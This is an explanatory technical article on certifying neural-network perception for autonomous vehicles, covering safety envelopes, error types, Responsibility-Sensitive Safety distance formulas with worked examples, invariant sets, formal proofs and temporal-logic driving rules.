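# Certifying learned perception against the safety envelopes of autonomous vehicles

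## Learned perception and the envelope it must respect

An autonomous vehicle drives without a human at the controls for all or part of a journey. Its software works out what surrounds the vehicle, chooses a path and speed, and operates the steering, throttle and brakes. The first of these tasks relies on learned perception, which consists of neural networks, with their sensors, that turn images or other sensor data into estimates such as the distance to the car ahead. Engineers train these networks on examples instead of programming them rule by rule, so no complete specification of their behaviour exists, and they sometimes err. A limit on the vehicle's own behaviour, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead, is much easier to specify. Certifying learned perception against such a limit means showing, with evidence that an independent assessor can check, that the vehicle will respect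 the limit even though it has only the networks' estimates of its surroundings.

### From camera to road and back

Take a car that follows another at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and estimates the gap between them by camera. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, divide a system like this into a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the vehicle's dynamics. The camera produces an image. The network locates the car ahead in that image and returns an estimate of the gap, say 55 m. The controller, typically conventional software, compares the estimate with the distance it should keep and sets the throttle or brake. The car then moves, the real gap changes, and the camera takes its next image from a new position. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*,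 write the whole cycle, known as the closed loop, in one line:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( s( x(t), e ) ) ) )

Here x(t) is the state at time step t, which in the example is the positions and speeds of both cars. The sensor function s turns that state, together with environmental conditions e such as lighting or road surface, into an image. The network h turns the image into an estimate, the controller g turns the estimate into a command, and f gives the state one step later. Engineers can usually write down f and g. Hsieh and colleagues do not try to prove anything about s, because designers don't know all the conditions in e or exactly how they affect an image.

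In a closed loop, an error in one frame affects later frames. If the network overstates the gap, the car speeds up or brakes too late, and the next image comes from closer behind the lead car. But the loop also limits the effect of isolated errors. At ten images a second, the car moves 2 m between images, so a single bad estimate hardly alters its speed before a better one replaces it. Hsieh and colleagues expect this smoothness to help in analyzing the whole system, because the analysis can overlook the occasional misclassification.

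Weather enters through e. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated a camera-based cruise control that follows a lead car. It used the object detector YOLO to estimate the distance and a second network, LaneNet, to estimate the position in the lane. Rain and fog could enlarge the errors, and in one of their scenes the detector failed to find a vehicle at all.

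Ground truth is the actual state of the vehicle and its surroundings. The safety envelope is the set of states the vehicle must stay within, or the rules it must follow over time, and engineers fix it before they judge the perception system. Miao and colleagues define the envelope by its complement, a set of unsafe states. In their lane-keeping example, a state is unsafe once the car's offset from the lane centre reaches half the lane width. For the following car, a state is unsafe when the true gap is shorter than a minimum that depends on both speeds. If the true gap is 50 m, the estimated gap is 55 m and the minimum lies between them, the car is outside its envelope while its software calculates that it is inside.

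Any claim about the envelope holds only for stated conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of road, weather, light and traffic conditions in which the developer intends the system to operate.

A simulator supplies ground truth automatically, and an instrumented test vehicle can measure it at some expense. But a vehicle in service has no access to it, as Mitra and colleagues point out. The car in the example has only its estimate of 55, so it cannot compare that estimate with the true value of 50.

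### Why nobody can specify "a car ahead" in pixels

Conventional safety engineering starts from a specification. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, assumes that developers can state completely what each component must do for safety and then check every stage of the design against that statement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) shows with the word "pedestrian" how perception breaks this assumption. A standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is very probably a pedestrian, but this description excludes a person in a wheelchair. "Less than 8 feet tall" covers nearly every pedestrian, but it also covers dustbins. The words in these rules need definitions too. A rule that mentions a leg requires another rule for which pixels make up a leg, and nobody has that rule either. Salay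 and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

A car ahead is no easier to define by its pixels. Two red lamps and a number plate describe the rear of many cars, but not a muddy van at dusk or a trailer carrying a boat. Any pattern of pixel values loose enough to fit them all would also fit many things that are not vehicles.

*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) treats the training images as an implicit specification of the goal that perception detect all and only the elements that affect control decisions, but finds neither the goal nor the images mathematically precise. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set is finite, may be unrepresentative, and can be thinnest on the dangerous cases because those are rare. They weighted the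 methods in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends them and found that about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods cannot be used without a specification. Even with one, about three quarters of the verification methods cannot be used if engineers cannot interpret the implementation, which is normally the case with a neural network.

The solution is to specify the quantity to be estimated from the image rather than the image itself. Mitra and colleagues observe that it is unrealistic to define lane markings by pixel values but easy to require that the estimated distance from the lane centre lie within some bound of the true distance. For the following car, the condition is |estimated gap − true gap| ≤ r. Studying the network will not give a value for r, because whether 5 m of error is tolerable depends on the speed, the brakes, the controller and the minimum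 distance in the envelope. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) illustrates such a bound with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 mph. A driver who keeps the needle 5 mph below the limit will not speed.

Perception requirements therefore have to be derived from safety goals for the whole vehicle. Safety engineers begin with a hazard (one of Salay and Czarnecki's examples is following a vehicle too closely), set a goal that mitigates it, and refine the goal into requirements on components. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) calls for perception requirements that specify a detection range and bounds on uncertainty and timing for each driving scenario.

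Safety arguments often don't connect the accuracy of perception to the safety of the vehicle. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) takes two sample claims from an earlier template for such arguments. One is that an automated vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The other is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template gives no way to get from the detector's percentage to the crash rate. Perception contracts are one attempt to supply this connection. They map each true state to the estimates that perception may return there without violating the safety envelope.

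### Equal errors, unequal danger

Salay and colleagues define a misperception as an output that differs from the correct output for the same input. The following car can have several kinds of misperception.

| Kind of error | Example | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object (false negative) | The network reports an empty lane | The car holds its speed or accelerates |
| False object (false positive) | The network reports a car where there is only a shadow | Needless braking, with a risk from traffic behind |
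| Wrong class | The network labels the car ahead as a cyclist | The software predicts the wrong movement |
| Wrong position or speed | The estimate is 55 m when the gap is 50 m | The car brakes too late or too gently |
| Late detection | The correct estimate arrives after a delay | The car has less distance left in which to brake |

Misclassifying an object can be dangerous even when the sensors detect it. In the fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, different sensors had detected the pedestrian. According to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), the perception system did not classify her consistently, so the vehicle could not predict her path.

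Within one kind, the danger still varies enormously. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, compare a parked car 50 m away in an adjacent lane with a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. A detector that misses either one loses the same amount of recall, the share of real objects that it finds. Kaul and colleagues convert each miss into the braking that it would demand. When the car ahead moves at a constant speed, their equations reduce to

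a = Δv² / ( 2 (R − Δv · t) )

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance, and t the delay between sensing and braking, for which they take 0.3 s. Suppose the lead car has slowed to 10 m/s while the follower still does 20. From 50 m away the follower needs about 1.1 m/s², which is gentle. If perception misses the lead car for 3.6 s, the gap shrinks to 14 m and the demand rises to about 4.5 m/s², inside the band that Kaul and colleagues label critical. At 5 m it would be 25 m/s², and they put the physical limit of emergency braking at 10.

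Long misses do occur on recorded drives. Kaul and colleagues found that, in one public dataset, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 s. In another, a tracking system followed a phantom for 19 s. The braking needed to respond to it was mild to moderate in every frame but added up to 7.2 m/s of unnecessary slowing. Ranking systems by their number of errors can even put them in the wrong order. The detector CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than the tracker AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer and caused about 50% more unnecessary speed loss.

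Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the chosen criticality thresholds. The true share could be higher or lower, because the filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes and maps, and in one dataset roughly 90% of the missed cars with a critical score were outside the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding cases worth a closer look, and explicitly not for certification.

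### What a test-set average leaves out

Most published results for perception are averages over a test set, which don't show where and when the errors occur. In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) note that the usual accuracy score treats errors on the car's own lane lines the same as errors on lines one lane over, although only errors on the car's own lines are likely to pull the steering off centre. They conclude that some recent gains in accuracy may not have improved lane keeping, and may even have made it worse.

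Average precision, the standard score for detectors, is a decent guide to which of two detectors will lead to better driving. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran 16 detectors in a simulator with the same driving software. Average precision had a correlation of 0.90 in magnitude with the number of collisions, and a variant that gives nearby objects more weight reached 0.955. This evidence is limited because all 16 detectors fed the same planning network, as Schreier and colleagues acknowledge, and half were snapshots from midway through training, which widens the spread in quality and makes a strong correlation easier to get. More importantly, a correlation only ranks detectors against each other, so even the best of the 16 could still lead to too many collisions.

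Results for complete driving models are broadly similar. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between a model's trajectory error on recorded data and its closed-loop driving score. A newer simulation-based score predicted closed-loop results far better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods, but the method it ranked third came fifth in closed-loop driving.

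Even an excellent average detection rate leaves the question open, because the effect of missed frames depends on whether they are consecutive. Suppose a detector running at ten frames a second finds the lead car in 99.9% of frames. In an hour of following, it processes 36,000 frames and misses the car in 36. If those misses are scattered over the hour, each lasts a tenth of a second and the loop absorbs it. If they occur in a row, as they might in a bank of fog, they produce the 3.6 s gap in the braking example. The score is 99.9% in both cases, and it describes only the conditions in the test set, which may differ from those on the road next winter.

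### Verification, validation, certification and monitoring

Verification checks a design or a component against a specification. In the development process that Salay and Czarnecki describe, engineers verify each design stage against the specification from the stage before. Verification can establish, sometimes by mathematical proof, that the following car keeps its minimum distance if the errors in its estimates stay within a given bound. It does not show whether that minimum distance was the right one, and a proof that uses a model of the brakes applies only to cars whose brakes behave as the model predicts.

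Validation checks whether the complete system does what people need from it in its ODD, mostly by running it in simulation, on a track and on public roads. It can expose a specification that was wrong from the start. However, tests only sample the possible situations. Mitra and colleagues note that simulation and field tests can handle full-scale systems but provide no guarantees.

In certification, an authority or an independent body examines the evidence and decides whether to accept it for a stated use. The certificate records that someone accountable found the argument sufficient on a given date, but it adds no new facts about the network. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They centre on a safety case, a structured argument with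 evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The law firm note Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stresses that the draft set no single performance threshold.

Once the vehicle is on the road, a runtime monitor checks perception or its consequences and can trigger a fallback such as braking, while manufacturers and authorities monitor whole fleets for reportable events. Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody anticipated. However, a runtime monitor has no ground truth on board, so it can detect implausible or inconsistent estimates but may miss errors that are plausible and consistent.

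Whichever of these activities supplies the evidence, the safety argument for the following car needs three claims:

1. The envelope is right: if the true gap never falls below the minimum, the car can avoid running into the one ahead, and a controller with correct estimates can keep it there.
2. Perception is good enough for the envelope: the estimates are close enough to ground truth, and arrive soon enough, that the same controller still keeps the true gap above the minimum.
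3. Deployment matches the assumptions: the roads, weather, traffic, vehicle and software are the ones for which somebody established the other two claims.

Any of these claims can fail alone. An envelope that assumes the lead car brakes less hard than it can permits a crash even when perception is flawless. Miao and colleagues started from a controller they assumed to be safe with perfect estimates, and report 45 simulated scenarios in which the real networks' estimates led it to violate safety. If a system passed every test in dry daylight, the claim about deployment fails when its owner drives it into fog, even though the software has not changed.

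## Writing the envelope as safe distances and invariant sets

To prove that a car can stay safe by keeping a minimum gap, engineers need a formula for that gap. The best-known one comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model that defines safe distances and how a car must respond when it loses them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They meant it to express mathematically the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. They wanted a car that never causes a crash, since it is impossible to guarantee that a car is never in one. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid neighbours that swerve into it.

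### The same-lane distance, term by term

The formula describes a worst case. The lead car suddenly brakes at the assumed maximum rate. The follower takes some time to react and may speed up before it brakes. It then brakes less hard than the lead car until it stops. The gap is safe if the follower still stops behind the lead car.

The follower's speed is v_r and the lead car's is v_f. There are four other parameters: the follower's response time ρ, the highest acceleration a it may apply during that time, the braking b_min it guarantees afterwards, and the hardest braking b_max expected of the lead car. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, interprets b_min as the hardest comfortable braking and b_max as the braking in an emergency stop.

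During the response time the follower covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², and its speed rises to v_r + a·ρ. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs v²/(2b) to stop, which gives the third term. The lead car also moves forward while it brakes, and the follower can use that distance, so the last term is negative:

d_min = max( 0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max) )

In the running example, both cars drive at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The terms are 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, so the minimum gap is 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving. Acceleration during the response time accounts for 5.4 m of this, nearly all of it because the follower starts braking from 21 m/s instead of 20. If the lead car has already slowed to 15 m/s, the minimum gap rises to 51.3 m.

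The formula compares only the two stopping points, which works because b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the lead car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo confirms this by checking the four possible patterns of the two speeds. If the follower braked harder than the lead car, the gap could be smallest in between, and the formula would not account for it.

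### The proper response

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous as soon as the gap is shorter than d_min, even if a crash is still far off. The follower must then give what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that, it must brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again. If it stops and the gap is still too short, it must not set off. The lead car must not brake harder than b_max.

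The proof that this rule prevents rear-end crashes is by induction over time. The follower has hit nobody before it first moves, and it may set off only if the gap is safe. If the gap is safe at some later moment and stays safe from then on, there is no crash, because the gap must become dangerous before it can reach zero. Otherwise there is a first dangerous moment, when the gap has just shrunk to d_min, and the derivation above shows that a proper response from that moment avoids contact. The response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, which waits for a safe gap before it moves. In both cases the follower has a safe gap when it drives on, so the same argument applies again.

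In traffic, the car applies the rule to each neighbour separately. Each neighbour gives an upper limit on acceleration, and the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to keep this property. If a lead car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it could have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another, and engineers would have to analyse all the vehicles together.

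Every step of the induction assumes that the follower responds within ρ and achieves b_min, and that the lead car neither reverses nor brakes harder than b_max. It also assumes that the gap shrinks gradually, but a car cutting in shrinks it abruptly.

### Responsibility after a cut-in

RSS defines a safe lateral distance much as it defines the longitudinal one. The distance must be large enough that if two neighbouring cars drift towards each other for the response time and then stop their sideways movement, a small margin remains between them. A situation counts as dangerous only when both the lateral and longitudinal distances are too short. Whichever distance became too short last determines how the cars must respond.

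Suppose a car in the next lane is 20 m ahead of the follower and moving at the same speed. The longitudinal distance is far below the safe minimum of 40.4 m, but this is harmless as long as the lateral distance is safe. If the other car then steers into the follower's lane, the lateral distance is the last to become unsafe, so both cars must stop moving sideways. The follower already complies because it is driving straight. If the other car keeps moving over, it is responsible for any resulting crash. If it had been 45 m ahead, the longitudinal distance would have been safe when it entered the lane, and the follower would have had to keep it safe.

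When the other party fails to respond properly, RSS still requires the follower to make an evasive manoeuvre if it can do so without breaching its duties to anyone else. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of veering into the next lane to avoid an object that suddenly appears, even if this breaks a rule about lane lines.

But the guarantee against a collision no longer holds. If the newcomer brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it has cut in, the follower would have to brake at about 5.7 m/s² after its half-second response time to avoid a collision, which is more than its guaranteed 4 m/s². RSS assigns fault in this case but does not ensure that nobody gets hurt.

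For two cars approaching each other head-on in one lane, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. With the example's parameters and each car travelling at 20 m/s, that is about 131 m.

### Invariant sets and barrier functions

The induction in RSS is a special case of a general method from control theory. A set C of safe states is a control invariant set if some control action always keeps the vehicle in it. With f for the vehicle's dynamics, u for the command and w for whatever the lead car does within the assumed limits, the condition is:

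for every x in C there is a u such that f(x, u, w) is in C for every allowed w

The condition covers a single step, but if it holds everywhere in C, a car that starts in C and picks such a command at every step never leaves C. A set of collision-free states is not necessarily invariant. A car 5 m behind another at 20 m/s has not hit anything, but no command would prevent a collision if the lead car braked hard.

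Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, identified the invariant set behind the RSS distance. The gap must not be negative, and it must satisfy

gap ≥ v_r²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

At 20 m/s the inequality requires a gap of only 25 m, because it describes a follower that starts braking immediately. The other 15.4 m of the RSS distance cover the response time. In the worst case, the follower speeds up to 21 m/s during the half-second delay while the lead car slows to 16 m/s, and the gap shrinks from 40.4 m to 39.1 m, which is exactly what the inequality requires at those speeds. The running example keeps 40.4 m as its envelope because that is the limit a car with a half-second delay has to check.

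A control barrier function expresses the same idea as a number. It is a function B of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. Its one-step condition is

B(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)·B(x(t)), with γ above 0 and at most 1

With γ = 1 this merely requires the next state to be in the set. Smaller values also limit how fast the car may approach the edge. In continuous time the condition becomes dB/dt ≥ −α·B for some positive α. For the following car, B can be the gap minus the right-hand side of the inequality above. If the lead car may brake at up to b_max at any moment, the condition then reduces to a cap on the follower's acceleration:

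acceleration ≤ b_min·( α·B/v_r − 1 )

If α is 1 per second and both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the follower may hold its speed at a gap of 45 m but not increase it. At 35 m it must brake at 2 m/s², and at 25 m at the full 4 m/s². RSS does not restrict the car until the gap falls to 40.4 m, and then requires the full 4 m/s² after the response time. The barrier function gives a smoother ride, but this simple version assumes that the car reacts instantly, and a real one would need extra distance for the delay. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) cites work by Khayatian and colleagues that used barrier functions to enforce RSS rules among connected cars.

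### Speed, rain and visibility as constraints

Some limits of the ODD enter the envelope as extra conditions on the state. For example, *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) requires the car's own speed to stay between zero and a legal maximum, and lists the permitted speeds of the other cars among its assumptions about the environment. Other limits change the envelope's parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest separate values for wet roads, ice and snow.

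Suppose rain reduces the follower's guaranteed braking from 4 to 3 m/s², and the engineers leave b_max at 8 m/s² because the lead car may have better tyres. The minimum gap then grows from 40.4 m to nearly 59 m.

A car's speed is limited by how far it can detect obstacles, because it must be able to stop for a stationary one at the edge of that range. In this case v_f is zero, and d_min must not exceed the detection range. At 20 m/s the example car needs 65.4 m. If fog reduces the range to 50 m, the car can drive at no more than 17.1 m/s, or 14.9 m/s if the road is also wet. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot, 2020) reports a range of 10 m for a simple collision-avoidance system tested in a simulator. That range would limit the example car to 6.3 m/s.

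Parked lorries and blind corners restrict the view in the same way, and one of the five common-sense rules behind RSS is to be careful where visibility is limited. The hidden obstacle may also be moving, so engineers have to assume a top speed for a child or cyclist who is still out of sight.

A proof that treats these values as fixed does not cover changes in conditions during the drive. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s, within its envelope, and fog cuts visibility to 50 m, the car is immediately outside its new envelope and needs about 0.7 s of braking to return to the permitted speed. Either the car must slow down before visibility drops, or its designers must show that briefly exceeding that speed is acceptable.

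### What proof tools have checked

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand. Later work repeated and extended them in formal logics, where every step follows explicit rules and software can check it.

Strauss and Mitsch used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, which describes programs that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Their model lets both cars choose any acceleration within their limits while the gap is safe, and imposes the proper response otherwise. They proved that the cars cannot collide, whether they are driving in the same direction or towards each other. They also proved that the safe distance, d_min, is minimal. If the cars start any closer, some behaviour within the assumptions leads to a crash.

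These results confirm the 2017 formula. The second also means that the 40.4 m gap can be shortened only by changing an assumption. The lateral case remains open. The proofs do not carry over directly, because a car has to stop before it can reverse, but its sideways movement can change direction without a pause. Strauss and Mitsch also left out tyre friction, which would have made the equations of motion much harder to handle.

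A second line of work concerns manoeuvres with several stages. A car that must pull over on the hard shoulder can obey every distance rule and still end up trapped in its lane. *Goal-aware* RSS adds the requirement that the car get where it is going. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the logic for this, dFHL, which extends a classic method for proving programs correct. Its statements have the form

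[P] α [Q] : S

and mean that if P holds when the program α starts, α will finish, Q will hold at the end, and S will hold throughout. For the following car, P is the safe distance, α the proper response and S the absence of a collision. Q can be a goal, such as having stopped at a chosen spot. Proofs of this kind fit together. If one manoeuvre ends in the condition that the next one needs, the two proofs combine into a proof of the sequence. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies this method to intersections by splitting each scenario into smaller ones.

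It is far harder to prove anything about the complete driving software, which usually contains learned components. To avoid having to do so, Hasuo recommends the simplex architecture. It combines an advanced controller that needs no verification, a simple baseline controller that carries out the proper response, and a decision module that switches to the baseline before the car violates its RSS condition. Safety then depends only on the decision module and the baseline controller.

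Kobayashi and colleagues modelled this arrangement for the pull-over manoeuvre in Event-B, a formal method that starts from an abstract model and adds detail in steps, each of which needs a proof. The core of these proofs is the one-step condition for invariant sets, which requires the invariant to hold after an event if it held before and the event's own conditions were met. Earlier work on the manoeuvre had not covered the correctness of the decision module. Kobayashi and colleagues derived the module's switching rule by trying to complete the proof. Under this rule, the advanced controller may stay in charge only if the car would still satisfy its safety condition after two more control cycles at full acceleration.

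They had to complete every proof by hand because the automatic provers handled real numbers poorly. They also assumed that all other cars drive at constant speed, a much milder assumption than sudden emergency braking.

Coverage is a larger limitation, because there are a great many driving scenarios and each needs its own rule and proof. Hasuo replies that a proven rule stays proven, so the collection can only grow, and that the simplex architecture protects the car wherever a rule exists. Where no rule exists, the advanced controller drives without that protection.

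### Driving functions that run off the vehicle

Dehler and colleagues extended RSS to cars that offload part of their computing to a nearby server over a mobile network. This saves energy and on-board computing power but lengthens the response time. They measured the response time by making a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car 500 times. The 99th percentile was 0.319 s when the car planned its own path and 0.450 s when the server did.

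With the speeds and accelerations of the running example, these times give minimum gaps of 34.7 m and 38.8 m. The car can wait until the gap falls to 36.4 m before handing planning back to its own computer, because the switch takes only 0.054 s if the on-board planner is already running at a low rate. This distance is the minimum for on-board planning plus the switch. Handing back whenever the gap falls below 38.8 m would cause more switches than necessary. Dehler and colleagues call the band between 36.4 m and 38.8 m *guarded*. The server keeps planning there while the car prepares to take over.

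In eight drives on public roads, the car entered the guarded state and recovered without a switch seven times. Six times it went from guarded to dangerous with its fallback ready. Four times it went straight from safe to dangerous, with no time to prepare the fallback. The drives were a proof of concept, with 0.3 s added to the response times to make critical situations easier to produce.

Setting ρ to the 99th percentile weakens the guarantee, because the RSS proof requires that the car's response time never exceed ρ. A system that runs ten times a second will exceed its 99th percentile about once every ten seconds. Dehler and colleagues argue that the next cycle follows within 0.1 s and will very probably be on time. This is a reasonable engineering judgement, but the theorem no longer covers every cycle.

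### The dispute over parameters

A critic of RSS can accept every line of the proof and still object to the numbers in it. Changing one parameter at a time in the example gives a wide range of minimum gaps:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 56.5 m |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| Lead car brakes at up to 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 32.0 m |
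| Lead car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one row over another, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge. The follower cannot know how good the lead car's brakes are, so a higher b_max makes the rule sound in more cases and the driving more defensive. At the extreme, the car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. Long gaps also encourage other drivers to cut in, a case the induction does not cover.

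Mild values are worse, because a car that relies on them has no proof of safety when reality exceeds them. If the lead car brakes at the physical limit of about 10 m/s² while the envelope allows for 8, a follower that obeys the rule at a gap of 40.4 m can be 5 m short of the distance it needs and hit the lead car at about 6 m/s. Read literally, RSS would blame the lead car, because its proper response included braking no harder than b_max. A driver who braked at 10 m/s² to avoid hitting a child would find that hard to accept. The choice of parameters therefore determines who is to blame for a crash as well as how far apart the cars drive.

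The usual answer is that a public authority should choose the values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, with different values for human and automated drivers if necessary. Hasuo singles out IEEE 2846 among the standardisation efforts that have drawn on RSS. The engineering body IEEE published this standard in 2022. It defines a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider in a safety model about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard a lead car may brake, but it leaves the numerical values open. These may have to be agreed region by region, since slides on the website of the US standards agency NIST, which promote RSS as a benchmark for regulators, describe the unwritten rules of the road as flexible and culturally dependent.

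Another way to shorten the safe distance is to allow more kinds of response. Hasuo cites a version of the same-lane rule in which the following car may swerve as well as brake, which permits a much shorter gap where the next lane is free. This version does not assume gentler behaviour from the lead car, but the following car must know that the next lane is free.

RSS helps certification because it limits the disagreement to four numbers that anyone can inspect. An assessor can ask for brake tests to support b_min and records of hard braking in traffic to support b_max.

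The remaining objection is that the formula requires true distances and speeds, which no choice of parameters can fix. Karunakaran and colleagues, who used the RSS distance to score simulated encounters with a pedestrian, explicitly excluded sensor uncertainty, and Kobayashi and colleagues left perception errors out of their proofs. With the lead car's speed reduced to 15 m/s, the minimum safe distance is 51.3 m. If the true gap is 50 m but the following car estimates it as 55 m, the car does not start the proper response.

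## Writing driving rules and perception requirements in temporal logic

The RSS distance applies to a single moment, but the proper response is a rule about what the car does over time. To check such a rule on a recorded or simulated drive, engineers write it in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. Linear temporal logic can express that braking must follow the loss of a safe gap, but not that it must follow within half a second. For this reason, *TR2MTL* (2024), a framework that uses a language model to translate traffic rules into formulas, does not rely on it. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, has time windows and applies directly to measured quantities such as speeds and distances.

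### Always, eventually and until

The smallest STL formula compares a quantity with a number, as in gap ≥ 40.4 m. "Not", "and" and "or" combine such comparisons, and three operators place them in time. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) uses these operators to write traffic rules. For a window from a to b seconds after the present moment, they mean:

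- always[a,b] φ: φ holds at every moment in the window.
- eventually[a,b] φ: φ holds at some moment in the window.
- φ until[a,b] ψ: ψ holds at some moment in the window, and φ holds from now up to that moment.

An operator without a time window applies to the rest of the recording. Similar operators cover the past. For example, once[a,b] φ means that φ held at some moment between a and b seconds ago.

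### By how much a drive satisfies a rule

A drive either satisfies a formula or violates it, but engineers usually want to know how close it came. The robustness value is positive if the drive satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) builds it from a signed distance, which for the formula gap ≥ d_min is simply gap − d_min. The values of longer formulas follow from those of their parts:

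| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| q ≥ c | q(t) − c |
| not φ | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the minimum of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the maximum of the two values |
| always[a,b] φ | the minimum value of φ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the maximum value of φ from t + a to t + b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | for each moment s from t + a to t + b, take the minimum of ψ's value at s and φ's values from t up to s; the result is the maximum over all s |

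"If φ then ψ" is short for "not φ, or ψ", so its value is the larger of the values of "not φ" and ψ. Suppose the gap exceeds the safe distance by 6, 2, −1 and 3 m at four successive moments. Then "always safe" has the value −1 m and "eventually safe" has the value 6 m.

Test software can use these numbers to search for failures. A simulated drive that scores 0.2 m is nearer to a violation than one that scores 6 m, so the software can adjust the scenario in the direction that lowers the score. But the "always" operator keeps only the worst moment, so a gap that is 1 m too short for a tenth of a second scores the same as one that stays 1 m too short for an hour. If a formula mixes quantities, such as distance and acceleration, the score also depends on how engineers scale metres against metres per second squared.

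### The response rule as a formula

The obvious way to write the envelope of the following car is

always ( gap ≥ d_min )

This formula fails as soon as another car cuts in. If a car moves into the lane 20 m ahead, with both cars at 20 m/s, the gap is 20.4 m shorter than the safe distance. The drive scores −20.4 m, and nothing the follower does afterwards can raise that score. The follower violates the rule whether it brakes at once or carries on, although the other driver created the danger.

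A better formula describes what the follower must do. With the parameters of the running example, it is

always ( if gap < d_min, then eventually[0, 0.5] ( ( braking ≥ 4 or speed = 0 ) until gap ≥ d_min ) )

Whenever the gap is too short, the car must start within half a second to brake at 4 m/s² or more, or stand still, until the gap is safe again. This matches the structure of an RSS rule, which Hasuo defines as a safety condition that software can check instantly, paired with a proper response.

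Suppose the newcomer holds its speed and the follower starts braking at 4.5 m/s² after 0.3 s. The gap is safe again about 1.1 s after the cut-in, partly because the follower needs less distance as it slows. If the follower keeps braking until it has half a metre to spare, it scores +0.5, the amount by which it braked harder than required. If it brakes at only 3 m/s², it scores −1.

The ordinary "until" requires the gap to become safe at some point, so a recording that ends while the car is still braking correctly would count as a violation. A "weak until", which drops that requirement, avoids this. The formula also omits RSS's limit on acceleration during the response time, so a complete version adds this condition: always ( if gap < d_min, then acceleration ≤ 2 ).

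### From traffic law to formulas

RSS has no legal force, but a car on a public road must obey traffic law. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has translated parts of that law into formulas. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, covers motorway driving and draws on the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (the treaty behind many national traffic laws), court decisions and advice from lawyers.

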